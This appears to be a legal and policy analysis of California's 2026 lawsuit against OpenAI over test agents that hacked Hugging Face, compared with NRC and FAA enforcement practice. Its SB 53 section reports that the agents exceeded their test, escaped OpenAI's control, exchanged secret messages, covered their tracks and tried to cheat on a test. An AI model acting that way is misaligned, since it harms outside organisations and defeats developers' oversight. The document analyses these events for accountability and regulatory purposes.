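The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, quotes the complaint as saying that the company handed over "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. If that is accurate, Bonta received almost none of the internal records that would show what managers knew before July. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to KPBS. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the attorney general's office several times, Myrow reported. Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI could have briefed the office and still withheld documents.

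Neither of the two claims concerns stonewalling. Bonta could have asked a court to enforce the subpoena and continued investigating, but suing gave him broader powers. Once a lawsuit is under way, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this process could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". The public might never see that account if the two sides settle before trial.

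Suing before he had the records also carries a risk for the state, because Bonta may have made allegations that the records do not support. On the day he filed the case, his office was still asking anyone with relevant information to come forward.

### What the state wants

Bonta is asking for injunctions, restitution, disgorgement and civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent, and OpenAI Group PBC, its for-profit business. Bonta also listed 100 unnamed defendants, a common practice in California that makes it easier to add people or companies later.

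The most important remedy would be an injunction, which according to Engadget would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The order would be hard to word, because a judge could not enforce a requirement as vague as "test safely." It could instead require OpenAI to have an outside expert check that a test environment is isolated before any agent with hacking skills runs in it. OpenAI would then know what to do, and the state could prove a violation by showing that a test had begun without the check. An intentional violation of such an order would carry a further penalty of up to $6,000, and each day it continued would count separately.

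Restitution and disgorgement fit the facts less well. Restitution returns money or property that the defendant obtained through unfair competition, so the state would have to identify people who paid OpenAI because of its misleading statements. Disgorgement requires the court to find profits that came from the unlawful conduct. OpenAI's unreleased model had no customers in July, so the state would have to argue that unsafe testing helped the company launch products sooner or save money on containment. To support either argument, the state would need the kind of internal records that Bonta says he has not received.

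### Would the July attack have broken SB 53?

Press accounts of the complaint describe only the two claims under older laws, and none mentions SB 53. Bonta may still have cited a breach of SB 53 as one of the "unlawful" practices in the unfair competition claim. The table compares the July attack with SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | What happened in July | Does it fit? |
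|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, causing death or injury | No report of stolen OpenAI weights or of any injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Damage far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion, as far as anyone has reported | No |
| Loss of control, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents, but nobody reported an injury | No |
| Deception of the developer, outside a test designed to elicit it, that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents exchanged secret messages and tried to cover their tracks | Arguably |

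To fit the attack into the last category, Bonta would have to show that the agents used deception to get around OpenAI's own controls or monitoring, not just to hide from Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that the attack happened during an evaluation, but this defense looks weak because the evaluation was designed to measure hacking skills, not whether agents would deceive their developer. Whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of a catastrophe is harder to settle. The state's experts could say that agents which break into a company unprompted might one day break into a hospital, while OpenAI's experts could say that agents trying to cheat on a test are far from killing 50 people.

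If the incident was reportable, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering its agents' role, until 4 August, to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. Its public announcement on 21 July would not automatically have met that duty. A charge over a late or missing report would not address Bonta's main complaint, which is that OpenAI should have run the test differently.

SB 53 is of little use on that point unless OpenAI broke a promise in its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had already accused the company in February of violating SB 53 over its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law set a low floor because developers choose their own plans. Bonta's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

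The older laws have other advantages for a prosecutor. They let a court order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53's enforcement section provides only for civil penalties. They also cover harm well below SB 53's thresholds for catastrophe. The Unfair Competition Law has no exemption for false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The older laws would also stay in force if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, a bill that could displace many of SB 53's duties.

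The penalty for each violation is much lower than under SB 53, and Bonta would need to prove 400 violations against one defendant to match a single maximum SB 53 penalty. He would also have to persuade a judge that OpenAI's conduct was unfair or unreasonable, while a missed deadline under SB 53 would be hard to dispute. Bonta could add SB 53 charges later if OpenAI's records showed that it had not followed its framework, which would be a sensible way to use both kinds of law.

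### The safety promises of 2025

OpenAI had also made safety commitments directly to Bonta's office. In October 2025 it reorganised its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' profits. Bonta supervises charities as California's attorney general, so he could have tried to block the change. He agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding. The memorandum kept the nonprofit in control and required the for-profit company's directors to consider only its mission when deciding safety and security questions.

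The memorandum also preserved a Safety and Security Committee on the nonprofit's board. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, the committee is responsible for overseeing safety practices in "model development and deployment" and can halt a model's release. The July attack happened during testing, before one of the models had been released, so the power to halt releases would not have prevented it. But the committee's duty to oversee development should have covered the test.

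A promise like this could help the state because OpenAI made it in writing to the official who is now suing, and because it is more definite than a general assurance about strict controls. If the committee never looked at how the company contained its most dangerous tests, Bonta could argue that OpenAI broke its promise. If the committee reviewed and approved those arrangements, OpenAI probably kept its promise, even if the committee judged poorly, because the company had promised oversight and had not guaranteed a result.

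Press accounts of the lawsuit do not mention the memorandum. But Bonta sued the Foundation as well as the business. He may have done so because he meant to rely on the committee's duties, or only because the Foundation controls the company. Campaigners want him to go further. According to the Economic Security Project, a coalition that includes Economic Security California had asked him to examine whether the Foundation was keeping its commitments and providing independent oversight. He could examine this under his powers over charities without proving either of the claims in this case.

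### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem since July. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened safeguards across its research systems. It had also created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. Pusateri added that the company took misalignment seriously and would continue to work constructively with the attorney general's office on industry-wide safety standards.

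He is right that the problem is common. Anthropic, Google and Meta have reported similar incidents, and in September Bonta said his office was examining Anthropic too. But a company can't usually escape liability by showing that others did the same thing. American courts treat an industry's normal practice as evidence of what is reasonable, but they can still find that the whole industry was careless. In a well-known 1932 case, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time. The comparison with other laboratories could help OpenAI more if it shows that nobody knew how to contain such agents, but it would hurt OpenAI if competitors had run similar tests with better monitoring.

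The argument about transparency deserves more weight. OpenAI published a policy on 16 September that favors disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", and Bonta drew on the company's disclosures in his complaint. If every disclosure is used as evidence, lawyers at other companies may advise saying less. However, 27 incidents were public while OpenAI admitted to more than 80, which weakens its position because it suggests that the company left most of them out of its public account. It may have had good reasons for some omissions, such as protecting an affected organisation that had not yet fixed a weakness.

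These statements are not a formal defense, which was not due before the middle of December because a defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. OpenAI could begin by arguing that the claims fail even if every alleged fact is true, and the nuisance claim is the more likely target. In his newsletter on 22 November, Bonta repeated that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. No ruling on either claim had been reported by then.

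### How the other lawsuits differ

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, ruled out suing because the 200-person startup had neither the money nor the time, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *OpenAI enfrenta processo nos EUA por suposta violação de lei sobre ciberataques* (2026). LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to sue in September because he thought "somebody" should.

On 12 November, four days before California sued, nonprofits asked a court to stop five companies from building new models. Such an order would address OpenAI's objection that California had singled it out. But the nonprofits would need evidence against each company, and a judge would probably hesitate to stop so much work at the request of private groups. California's request is easier to grant because OpenAI could obey an order for safer testing and still build new models.

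Florida's lawsuit of 1 June came before the July attack and concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, put speed and profit ahead of safety and disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. According to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, four of the ten counts allege deceptive and unfair trade practices, two allege negligence, two rely on product liability, and the others allege fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

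Florida can point to users who say the chatbot harmed them, so product defect claims make some sense in its case. Bonta compared AI models to cars and toys when he announced his lawsuit, but he did not bring a product liability claim. Such a claim normally requires an injured person or damaged property, and nobody bought the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face.

The other big difference is that Florida is suing Altman personally. To win that part of the case, the state needs evidence of what he knew and did that connects him to the decisions that caused harm. California has named only the two organisations, so Bonta can rely on what the company did and said without proving any one executive's role. Bonta could still replace one of the 100 unnamed defendants with an executive if OpenAI's internal messages showed who had approved the July test.

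## How are violations charged in nuclear power?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian reactors, has inspectors working inside the plants and requires operators to give it accurate information. This gives it better access to information than California's attorney general had when he sued OpenAI, before he had seen most of the company's internal records. The NRC has had a published policy on charging violations since 1980. It issued a full edition in August 2025 (NRC, 2025) and revised it in February 2026.

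### From the licence to a finding

A company needs an NRC licence to run a reactor, and the licence comes with detailed technical conditions. Breaking a condition, a regulation or an order is a violation. The company is also responsible for what its employees and contractors do.

The NRC bases at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. They can watch the control room, walk through the buildings and check whether a valve is in the right position. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices carry out larger inspections. Inspectors can therefore find a breach before it causes an accident. By contrast, officials learned of most of the AI incidents of 2026 only afterwards, from a developer, a victim or an outside researcher.

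The NRC colour-codes most reactor inspection findings by safety significance, with green for very low, white for low to moderate, yellow for substantial and red for high. In December 2025 the NRC issued the Tennessee Valley Authority a notice of violation with a white finding because loudspeakers at its Watts Bar plant did not work and it had not dealt with the problem adequately. The emergency planning rules cover such equipment, according to the NRC's *2025 Reactor Actions*. Coloured findings do not normally lead to a fine unless the violation had actual consequences.

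The NRC uses four severity levels instead of colours if a violation caused actual harm, hindered the agency's oversight or was wilful. It also uses them for licensees that the colour system doesn't cover, such as hospitals and laboratories. The table gives the base penalties for a power reactor in the August 2025 edition.

| Severity level | What the violation caused or could have caused | Base penalty for a power reactor |
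|---|---|---|
| I | Serious consequences for safety or security | $360,000 |
| II | Significant consequences | $288,000 |
| III | Moderate consequences | $180,000 |
| IV | Little or no potential consequence, but more than a minor concern | Normally none |

Smaller licensees pay much less. The level I figure for a university or medical user is $18,000.

### How the NRC sets a penalty

Before deciding on a serious charge, the NRC usually offers the company a conference to present its side, and sometimes mediation. If the NRC then issues a notice of violation, the company normally has to reply in writing, explaining why the violation happened, what it has corrected, what it still has to correct and when it will fully comply. The company can also dispute the charge. Most level IV violations don't go through these steps, because the NRC records them without a formal notice if the company fixes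 them within a reasonable time.

For levels I to III, the penalty depends mainly on whether the company found the problem itself and whether it corrected it promptly and thoroughly. A company that did both normally pays nothing. If it did only one, it pays the base penalty, and if it did neither, it pays double that. For a company's first non-wilful level III violation in about two years, the NRC considers only the correction and normally charges no more than the base penalty.

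Suppose a reactor operator that received a level III notice last year fails to send a required report about a faulty safety system, and the NRC rates this failure level III too. If the operator discovers the omission in its own audit and fixes the cause, it pays no fine. If an inspector finds the omission in a file that managers should have checked, the operator pays $180,000 if it acts quickly and $360,000 if it doesn't.

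Doubling has little effect on penalties for the worst violations, because the law caps them at $372,240 per violation per day. A level I penalty of $360,000 can therefore rise by only $12,240. The NRC can reach a larger sum when a violation continues, because federal regulations (eCFR) count each day as a separate violation. The agency may charge for the extra days if a company knew of a violation of at least level III and failed to take a clear opportunity to correct it. SB 53 has no such provision for a late report like Larkspur's.

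In practice the NRC rarely fines anyone. It took 71 serious enforcement actions in 2025, and 56 ended in a notice without a penalty, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). Twelve notices carried penalties, worth $203,400 in total, none against a reactor operator. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 shows 14 notices with penalties, worth $188,000. The agency considers the large share without penalties a good sign, because it means most companies find and correct their own violations. That follows from how the policy works, but the figures leave out violations that nobody found.

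The NRC's penalties for a year add up to about a fifth of one maximum penalty under SB 53. Reactor operators have more reason to fear orders, which the NRC can use to change, suspend or revoke a licence. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses about $960,000 in sales each day it is shut down, more than twice the NRC's maximum daily penalty.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

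The legal maximum rose from $362,814 to $372,240 in January 2025, according to the NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). The NRC (2026) explained that the maximum stayed the same in 2026 because a government shutdown left officials without the inflation figure they needed. The August 2025 table did not reflect the 2025 increase. The policy's formula rounds the maximum down to the nearest $10,000, so the top base penalty should have been $370,000.

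The revision that the NRC (2026) put into effect on 27 February made mostly minor changes. It added a section on lost radioactive material, changed the guidance on charging individuals, and removed the verbal descriptions of the colours, though the colours themselves remain in use. According to Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025), the revision also defined terms such as "repetitive" and "isolated" and settled which year's penalty amount applies. The August edition had used the date of the violation in one passage and the date of assessment in another. The date of assessment now applies, so a company can't keep an older, lower penalty amount by delaying a case.

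The cut in inspections matters more. On 25 March 2026 the commissioners voted for changes that, with others already made or proposed, reduce baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) put the reduction in security inspection resources at 50 per cent. The resident inspectors stay, although the NRC acknowledged that seven of their offices fell below 90 per cent staffing in 2025.

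The NRC argues that some inspections took a lot of time and found very little. The industry's record supports this, since 90 of the 95 reactors under oversight were in the highest performance category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. But the plants earned that record under the old inspections, so it doesn't show how they will perform under lighter ones. One commissioner, in a vote the NRC published, supported reorganising the resident inspectors' work but warned that the difficulty would lie in the details.

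The NRC (2026) also expects its inspectors to record fewer findings of very low significance. Operators must still correct every violation, but an unrecorded small fault is harder to use later as evidence that a company keeps making the same mistake.

### Wilful violations and misleading information

The NRC considers a violation wilful if somebody commits it deliberately or with careless disregard for the rules. Careless disregard is close to recklessness in the *Model Penal Code*. If a technician forgets a routine inspection round, the lapse might be a level IV violation. If he signs the log for a round he never made, the NRC would typically consider level III or higher, even though the equipment was in the same condition both times. The NRC also considers how senior the person was and whether anyone gained from the violation. It may still decide not to issue a formal notice for an isolated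 act by a junior employee if the company reports it promptly and takes strong action.

If a violation is wilful, the NRC can also issue an order that takes effect immediately, before any hearing. The agency treats wilful violations severely because it can't check everything itself and relies on what operators tell it.

Under 10 CFR 50.9, the information a reactor operator gives the NRC must be complete and accurate in all material respects. An honest mistake can break this rule, because it requires no particular state of mind. The NRC considers honesty when it chooses its response, and it generally takes no enforcement action if the operator corrects an error before the agency relies on the information or questions it. By contrast, a statement covered by SB 53's good-faith exemption is not a violation.

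The other regulation, 10 CFR 50.5, covers deliberate misconduct by individuals, including contractors' staff. It applies to people who intentionally do something they know is against the rules, or who submit information they know is materially incomplete or inaccurate. Careless disregard is enough to make a company's violation wilful, but not to charge a person with deliberate misconduct. The NRC can bar violators from the work it regulates.

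The policy also covers what an operator must have known to be charged with failing to report, which SB 53 leaves open in Larkspur's case. The NRC will not normally charge an operator with failing to report a condition it didn't know about, but it normally will if the operator knew the facts and didn't realise it had to report them. Under this approach, Larkspur could argue in its defence that its engineers had not yet understood the odd logs, but not that nobody had read the reporting rule.

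### Davis-Besse

The best-known American case of misleading a nuclear regulator began in August 2001, when the NRC asked operators about cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor vessel head, the steel lid above the fuel. Water that leaks through such cracks contains boric acid, which corrodes ordinary steel. NRC staff wanted the most vulnerable plants, including Davis-Besse in Ohio, to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in the spring.

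That autumn, in letters and meetings, FirstEnergy told the NRC that its earlier inspections had been more complete than they were. Boric acid deposits had hidden much of the head from view. The NRC agreed to a compromise and let the reactor run until February 2002.

In March 2002, workers repairing a nozzle found a cavity about the size of a football. Acid had eaten through roughly six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the hot, pressurised water. The lining did not break, and nobody was hurt. If it had broken, the reactor would have started losing its cooling water, and the plant would have depended on its emergency systems to keep the fuel from melting. The reactor stayed shut for two years.

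In April 2005 the NRC proposed a civil penalty of $5.45 million, its largest at the time, and FirstEnergy paid. Most of the penalty was for running the reactor with a leak, and a small part was for the inaccurate information. The legal maximum was then a little over $100,000 per violation per day, so the NRC had to charge for many days to reach that total.

The criminal case cost FirstEnergy about five times as much. In January 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million, part of it for community projects, under a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department. FirstEnergy acknowledged that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false representations to the NRC.

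### Why a jury and a board disagreed about David Geisen

Prosecutors also charged two engineers and a contractor over what the company had told the NRC. Juries convicted both engineers on some counts, and one jury acquitted the contractor. One of the engineers, David Geisen, was the plant's manager of design engineering and had approved letters to the NRC and briefed its staff. A jury found him guilty on three of five counts in October 2007. The judge sentenced him to probation, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2010.

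The NRC had brought its own case against Geisen in January 2006, issuing an order that barred him for five years from work it regulates. He asked for a hearing before an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of administrative judges. In August 2009 the board set the order aside by two votes to one, because the NRC's staff had not proved that he knew the statements were false. The commissioners let that decision stand the following year. The order had taken effect immediately, so Geisen had been out of the industry for more than three and a half years when the board ruled.

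The board could reach a different result from the jury, even though the jury needed stronger proof, because the two did not have to answer the same question. The judge had told the jurors that they could convict Geisen if he deliberately ignored a high probability that the statements were false, a doctrine known as deliberate ignorance. The NRC's staff had accused him of actually knowing they were false, so the board had to decide whether he did. Jurors don't give reasons, so nobody can tell whether they found actual knowledge or deliberate ignorance. The board's majority therefore refused to treat the verdict as settling the question.

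The judges also disagreed about the evidence. Geisen had received documents about the deposits, and prosecutors argued that he must have understood them. The majority thought he might have honestly relied on what colleagues told him about inspections he had not carried out himself. A manager who receives a report may not read it closely, or remember it months later when he approves a letter. The dissenting judge thought the staff had proved its case.

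An enforcer could avoid this outcome by choosing its accusation more carefully. The NRC could charge FirstEnergy under 50.9 without proving what Geisen knew, because the information was inaccurate regardless of who knew it. It needed proof of his knowledge only to punish him personally. In its case against Sam Altman, Florida alleges several levels of fault, so it may not have to prove the most serious one.

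### What carries over to AI

AI regulators could most easily copy the NRC's credit for finding and fixing a problem. A developer that searched its old test logs and promptly fixed what it found might then pay no penalty. The credit also has a useful limit, because the NRC does not give it automatically to a company that learns of a problem only because something has gone wrong. The NRC considers how easy the problem was to see and whether the company missed earlier chances to find it. An AI developer whose monitoring had been weak for months might therefore still have to pay.

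Severity levels would be harder to transfer to AI. Engineers know how boric acid attacks steel, and they can measure the remaining metal and calculate the pressure it will bear. They can also estimate how much a broken pump raises the chance of a meltdown. Nobody can yet make such estimates for an AI agent that leaves its test environment, so experts would dispute whether an incident was "serious" or only "moderate". A regulator could base the levels on simpler facts, such as how long the agent was outside, what it could reach and whether anyone was watching. Those facts are easier to prove, but they are only a rough guide to how close the incident came to a catastrophe.

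Nuclear inspection also depends on the site, because a reactor stays in one place and an inspector can check the same valve every week. An AI developer can run copies of a model in several data centres and change its test environments overnight, so a resident inspector would need access to logs and internal messages more than an office near the machines. METR's staff at Anthropic have something like this access, but they can't issue a notice of violation.

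A nuclear plant needs a licence from the NRC to operate, so the NRC can also order it to shut down. American frontier developers need no comparable safety approval, although Anthropic has proposed letting the government block unsafe models. Until Congress or a state creates such a power, an official who wants to stop a dangerous test generally has to persuade a judge.

Legislators could impose a duty like 50.9 on AI developers, requiring them to give regulators complete and accurate information, without licensing them or waiting for the science to be settled. They could treat good faith as a reason for a lower penalty instead of a full defense. The NRC had resident inspectors at Davis-Besse but still relied on FirstEnergy's account of what its workers had seen on the reactor head. California's Office of Emergency Services has no inspectors inside the laboratories, so it depends even more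 on what developers write in their confidential risk summaries.

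## How are violations charged in aviation?

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American pilots, airlines and aircraft manufacturers. Like the NRC, it is more lenient towards a company that finds and fixes its own mistake, but it often goes further and brings no charge. Its inspectors can close a case by having a pilot retrained or an airline rewrite a procedure. A few cases end in criminal court, as Boeing's did after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people.

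### When the FAA corrects instead of punishing

The FAA adopted this approach in 2015, partly because it believed that punishment sometimes stopped people from talking openly about mistakes, according to Aviation Week's *Will The FAA Reverse Its Compliance Philosophy?*. Under the current order, the *Federal Aviation Administration Compliance Program* (2022), FAA staff normally respond to simple mistakes, flawed procedures, misunderstandings and lapses in skill by looking for the cause, agreeing on a remedy and checking that it worked. They use legal enforcement when a violation is intentional, reckless or creates an unacceptable risk, or when someone refuses or fails to fix a problem. Repeated violations may also lead to legal enforcement.

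Suppose an airline's mechanics follow an outdated page of a maintenance manual because a computer failed to replace it. The FAA would probably ask the airline to repair the system and check the affected aircraft. If a supervisor knew the page was outdated and told the mechanics to use it anyway, the FAA would probably seek a penalty, although the mechanics did the same work in both cases. Inspectors therefore have to judge someone's state of mind before they know what kind of case they have.

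The order is only guidance, so a new administrator could change it fairly easily. In 2025 Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy suggested that pilots who disobey air traffic controllers should lose their licences. Kent Jackson, the aviation lawyer who wrote the Aviation Week article, replied that harsh enforcement does not make flying safer and would require more inspectors and lawyers. He is surely right about the cost. The FAA has since become stricter about drones. Under a policy it adopted in January 2026, staff must take enforcement action if a drone endangers the public or breaks airspace restrictions, according to AAAE's *FAA Establishes New Policy Aimed at Increasing Enforcement Actions*. Previously they often settled such cases through education.

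### Reports that protect the person who makes them

Correction works only if somebody tells the FAA what went wrong. Three reporting schemes offer protection in return for that information.

| Scheme | Who reports, and to whom | What the reporter gains | What forfeits the protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, mechanics, controllers and others, to the space agency NASA | The FAA may still record a violation but imposes no fine or suspension | A deliberate act, a crime or an accident; a lack of qualification or competence; a violation found in the previous five years; a report sent more than ten days after the violation, or after the reporter learned of it |
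| Aviation Safety Action Program | Employees of a participating company, to a committee that includes the FAA, the company and usually a union | Correction instead of legal enforcement | Intentional disregard for safety, deliberate falsification, crime, or drug or alcohol use |
| Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program | A company, to the FAA | No civil penalty | A deliberate violation; a disclosure made after the FAA has already learned of the problem; failure to stop the violation at once or to carry out an agreed fix |

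Suppose a captain misreads an instruction on 3 May and climbs 500 feet too high. If she reports it to NASA on 10 May, the FAA can still find that she broke the rule, perhaps because a controller reported her, but it will not suspend her licence. If she waits until 20 May, she loses that protection. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. NASA cannot punish pilots, so they have good reason to trust it with their mistakes.

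### Penalties and action against certificates

The FAA can punish a violation by seeking a civil penalty or by acting against a certificate, the licence that lets a pilot fly, an airline operate or a manufacturer build aircraft. In 2024 Congress raised the general maximum penalty for larger companies to $75,000 per violation. For individuals and small businesses, the maximum for most safety violations is generally under $20,000. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress set a separate maximum of $1 million for each violation by a manufacturer that knowingly withholds safety-critical information when seeking approval for a design.

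A National Law Review article on the FAA's sanction rules explains that cooperation can reduce a penalty. A 90-day certificate suspension may cost a pilot far more than any fine, and an airline cannot fly without its certificate. Certificate holders can appeal a suspension or revocation to the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent agency that investigates accidents. In an emergency, the FAA can make either take effect immediately.

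### Manufacturers' employees who act for the regulator

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some manufacturers to do part of the work. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing pays selected employees who represent the FAA when they carry out approved functions, including some inspections and certifications.

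This gives the FAA access to people who know the aircraft well, but the managers who want an aircraft delivered on time may influence those people's pay and promotion. In August 2020 the FAA proposed penalties of $1.25 million against Boeing, alleging that managers in South Carolina had put undue pressure on such employees or interfered with their work (FAA, 2020). Most of that sum, $1,066,655, was for giving the programme an improper structure. The FAA could therefore charge Boeing for undermining the checks without having to prove that any aircraft was unsafe.

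AI developers also test their own models, but no regulator delegates that work to them as aviation regulators do. If a manager at Larkspur pressed a tester to approve a model, the pressure itself would not violate SB 53. To bring a case, the attorney general would need a broken promise in the company's framework, a false public statement or retaliation against a whistleblower. A legislature could copy the aviation rule by giving a few named testers a legal duty to the state and penalising anyone who interfered with them. The inspectors' work would be harder to copy, because an inspector at Boeing checks whether an aircraft matches an approved design, while a tester at Larkspur has no official standard for deciding whether a model is safe enough.

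### What Boeing told one FAA office but not another

The criminal case against Boeing concerned the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the 737 MAX's nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS to work only in a sharp, high-speed turn that passengers would not normally experience, but later extended it to almost all flying speeds, including those around takeoff and landing.

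According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing, two groups at the FAA needed to know about MCAS. Boeing disclosed the change to staff in the group that decided whether the aircraft was airworthy, but not to the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decided how much training pilots would need. In August 2016 the Aircraft Evaluation Group provisionally approved training on a computer or tablet, which took a few hours and was much cheaper for airlines than flight simulator sessions. Boeing had wanted this result because cheap training made the MAX easier to sell.

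On 15 November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX saw MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. Neither of them corrected the evaluators' mistake. A week later the chief pilot proposed deleting MCAS from the evaluators' draft report, saying it operated outside normal flying conditions, and he repeated the request in January 2017. The evaluators agreed, and their final report left out MCAS. So did the manuals that American airlines gave their pilots.

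A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. MCAS, an automated flight-control system, had activated on both flights. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States, which includes conspiring to obstruct a federal agency's work by dishonest means, even if the government loses no money.

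Prosecutors therefore had to prove that people at Boeing had agreed to deceive the evaluators, and they had the messages as evidence. They did not have to prove that MCAS was badly designed, that anyone at Boeing knew it was dangerous or that it caused the crashes. A federal prosecutor could use the same law against an AI developer that conspired to mislead a federal agency about its test results. The law would not cover a misleading risk summary that Larkspur sent to California's Office of Emergency Services, because it protects only the federal government. The case also shows that a company can be honest with one office and still deceive another, a risk that will grow if several agencies receive reports on the same model.

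### The $2.5 billion agreement

Boeing admitted the facts and accepted a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. The agreement was worth $2,513.6 million:

- $1,770 million in compensation to airlines for losses while the MAX was grounded, less anything Boeing had already paid them
- $500 million for the families of those who died
- $243.6 million as a criminal penalty

The penalty was less than a tenth of the total. Under federal sentencing guidelines, prosecutors started with Boeing's gain, which they took to be the $243.6 million that simulator training would have cost it. They then scored Boeing's culpability, adding points because someone with substantial authority had been involved and subtracting points for cooperation. The score allowed a penalty between one and two times the gain, and they chose the minimum. The penalty therefore only cancelled the saving, which is a weak deterrent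 if a company has some chance of not being caught.

The Justice Department decided that Boeing did not need an independent monitor. It argued that the misconduct was not widespread, that senior managers had not facilitated it and that other employees had told the airworthiness staff about the change. Boeing would instead report on its own compliance programme. The decision was generous, given that Boeing had frustrated the investigation for its first six months.

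### Why a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot

Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot, was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges over the MAX. A grand jury indicted him in October 2021 on two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts and four counts of wire fraud (using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money by deception). The wire fraud counts concerned airlines that had paid Boeing for aircraft without knowing about the change to MCAS.

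Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the first two counts in February 2022. The law required a false statement about an aircraft "part", and he ruled that MCAS was not one because it was "intangible computer code", as Business Recorder reported. Boeing had admitted in its own agreement a year earlier that MCAS was a part under the same law, but that admission did not bind Forkner. Older safety crimes may be hard to apply to AI for the same reason, since many of them cover physical products.

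The trial on the other four counts lasted only a few days. Forkner's lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the changes to MCAS and that Boeing and FAA officials had made him a scapegoat (Koenig, 2022, *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*). Prosecutors relied heavily on his messages, but the most famous one helped both sides. It suggested that he knew in November 2016 that the evaluators had the wrong information, but also that he had given them that information honestly. The jury acquitted him in less than two hours.

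Godlewski reports in *Former Boeing Tech Pilot Found Not Guilty in 737 Max Case* that one juror thought the case was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication". That does not contradict Boeing's admission. Boeing had settled a different charge without a trial, and it was responsible for what all its employees did. To convict Forkner, prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he himself intended to defraud the airlines. Prosecutors who charged an AI safety manager over a misleading report could face the same difficulty if other teams had kept the manager poorly informed.

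### The breach, the rejected plea and the dismissal

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Four key bolts were missing. In May the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to create and enforce a proper anti-fraud programme. According to JD Supra, Boeing had failed, among other things, to extend the programme to quality control and manufacturing. This mattered because Boeing certifies to the FAA that each new aircraft is airworthy, and the employee who signs relies on the company's build records, so the certificate may be false if those records are false.

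The breach allowed prosecutors to revive the original charge. In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty and pay another $243.6 million. O'Connor rejected the plea agreement in December, objecting to the role of diversity in choosing an independent monitor and to the court's limited part in that choice. The Justice Department then negotiated a non-prosecution agreement, which Boeing signed in May 2025. Boeing promised to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety improvements, and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor, according to Fortune (2025).

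O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He thought the agreement failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, but he said he had no authority to reject the government's decision, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Prosecutors can bring the charge again if Boeing breaks the new agreement.

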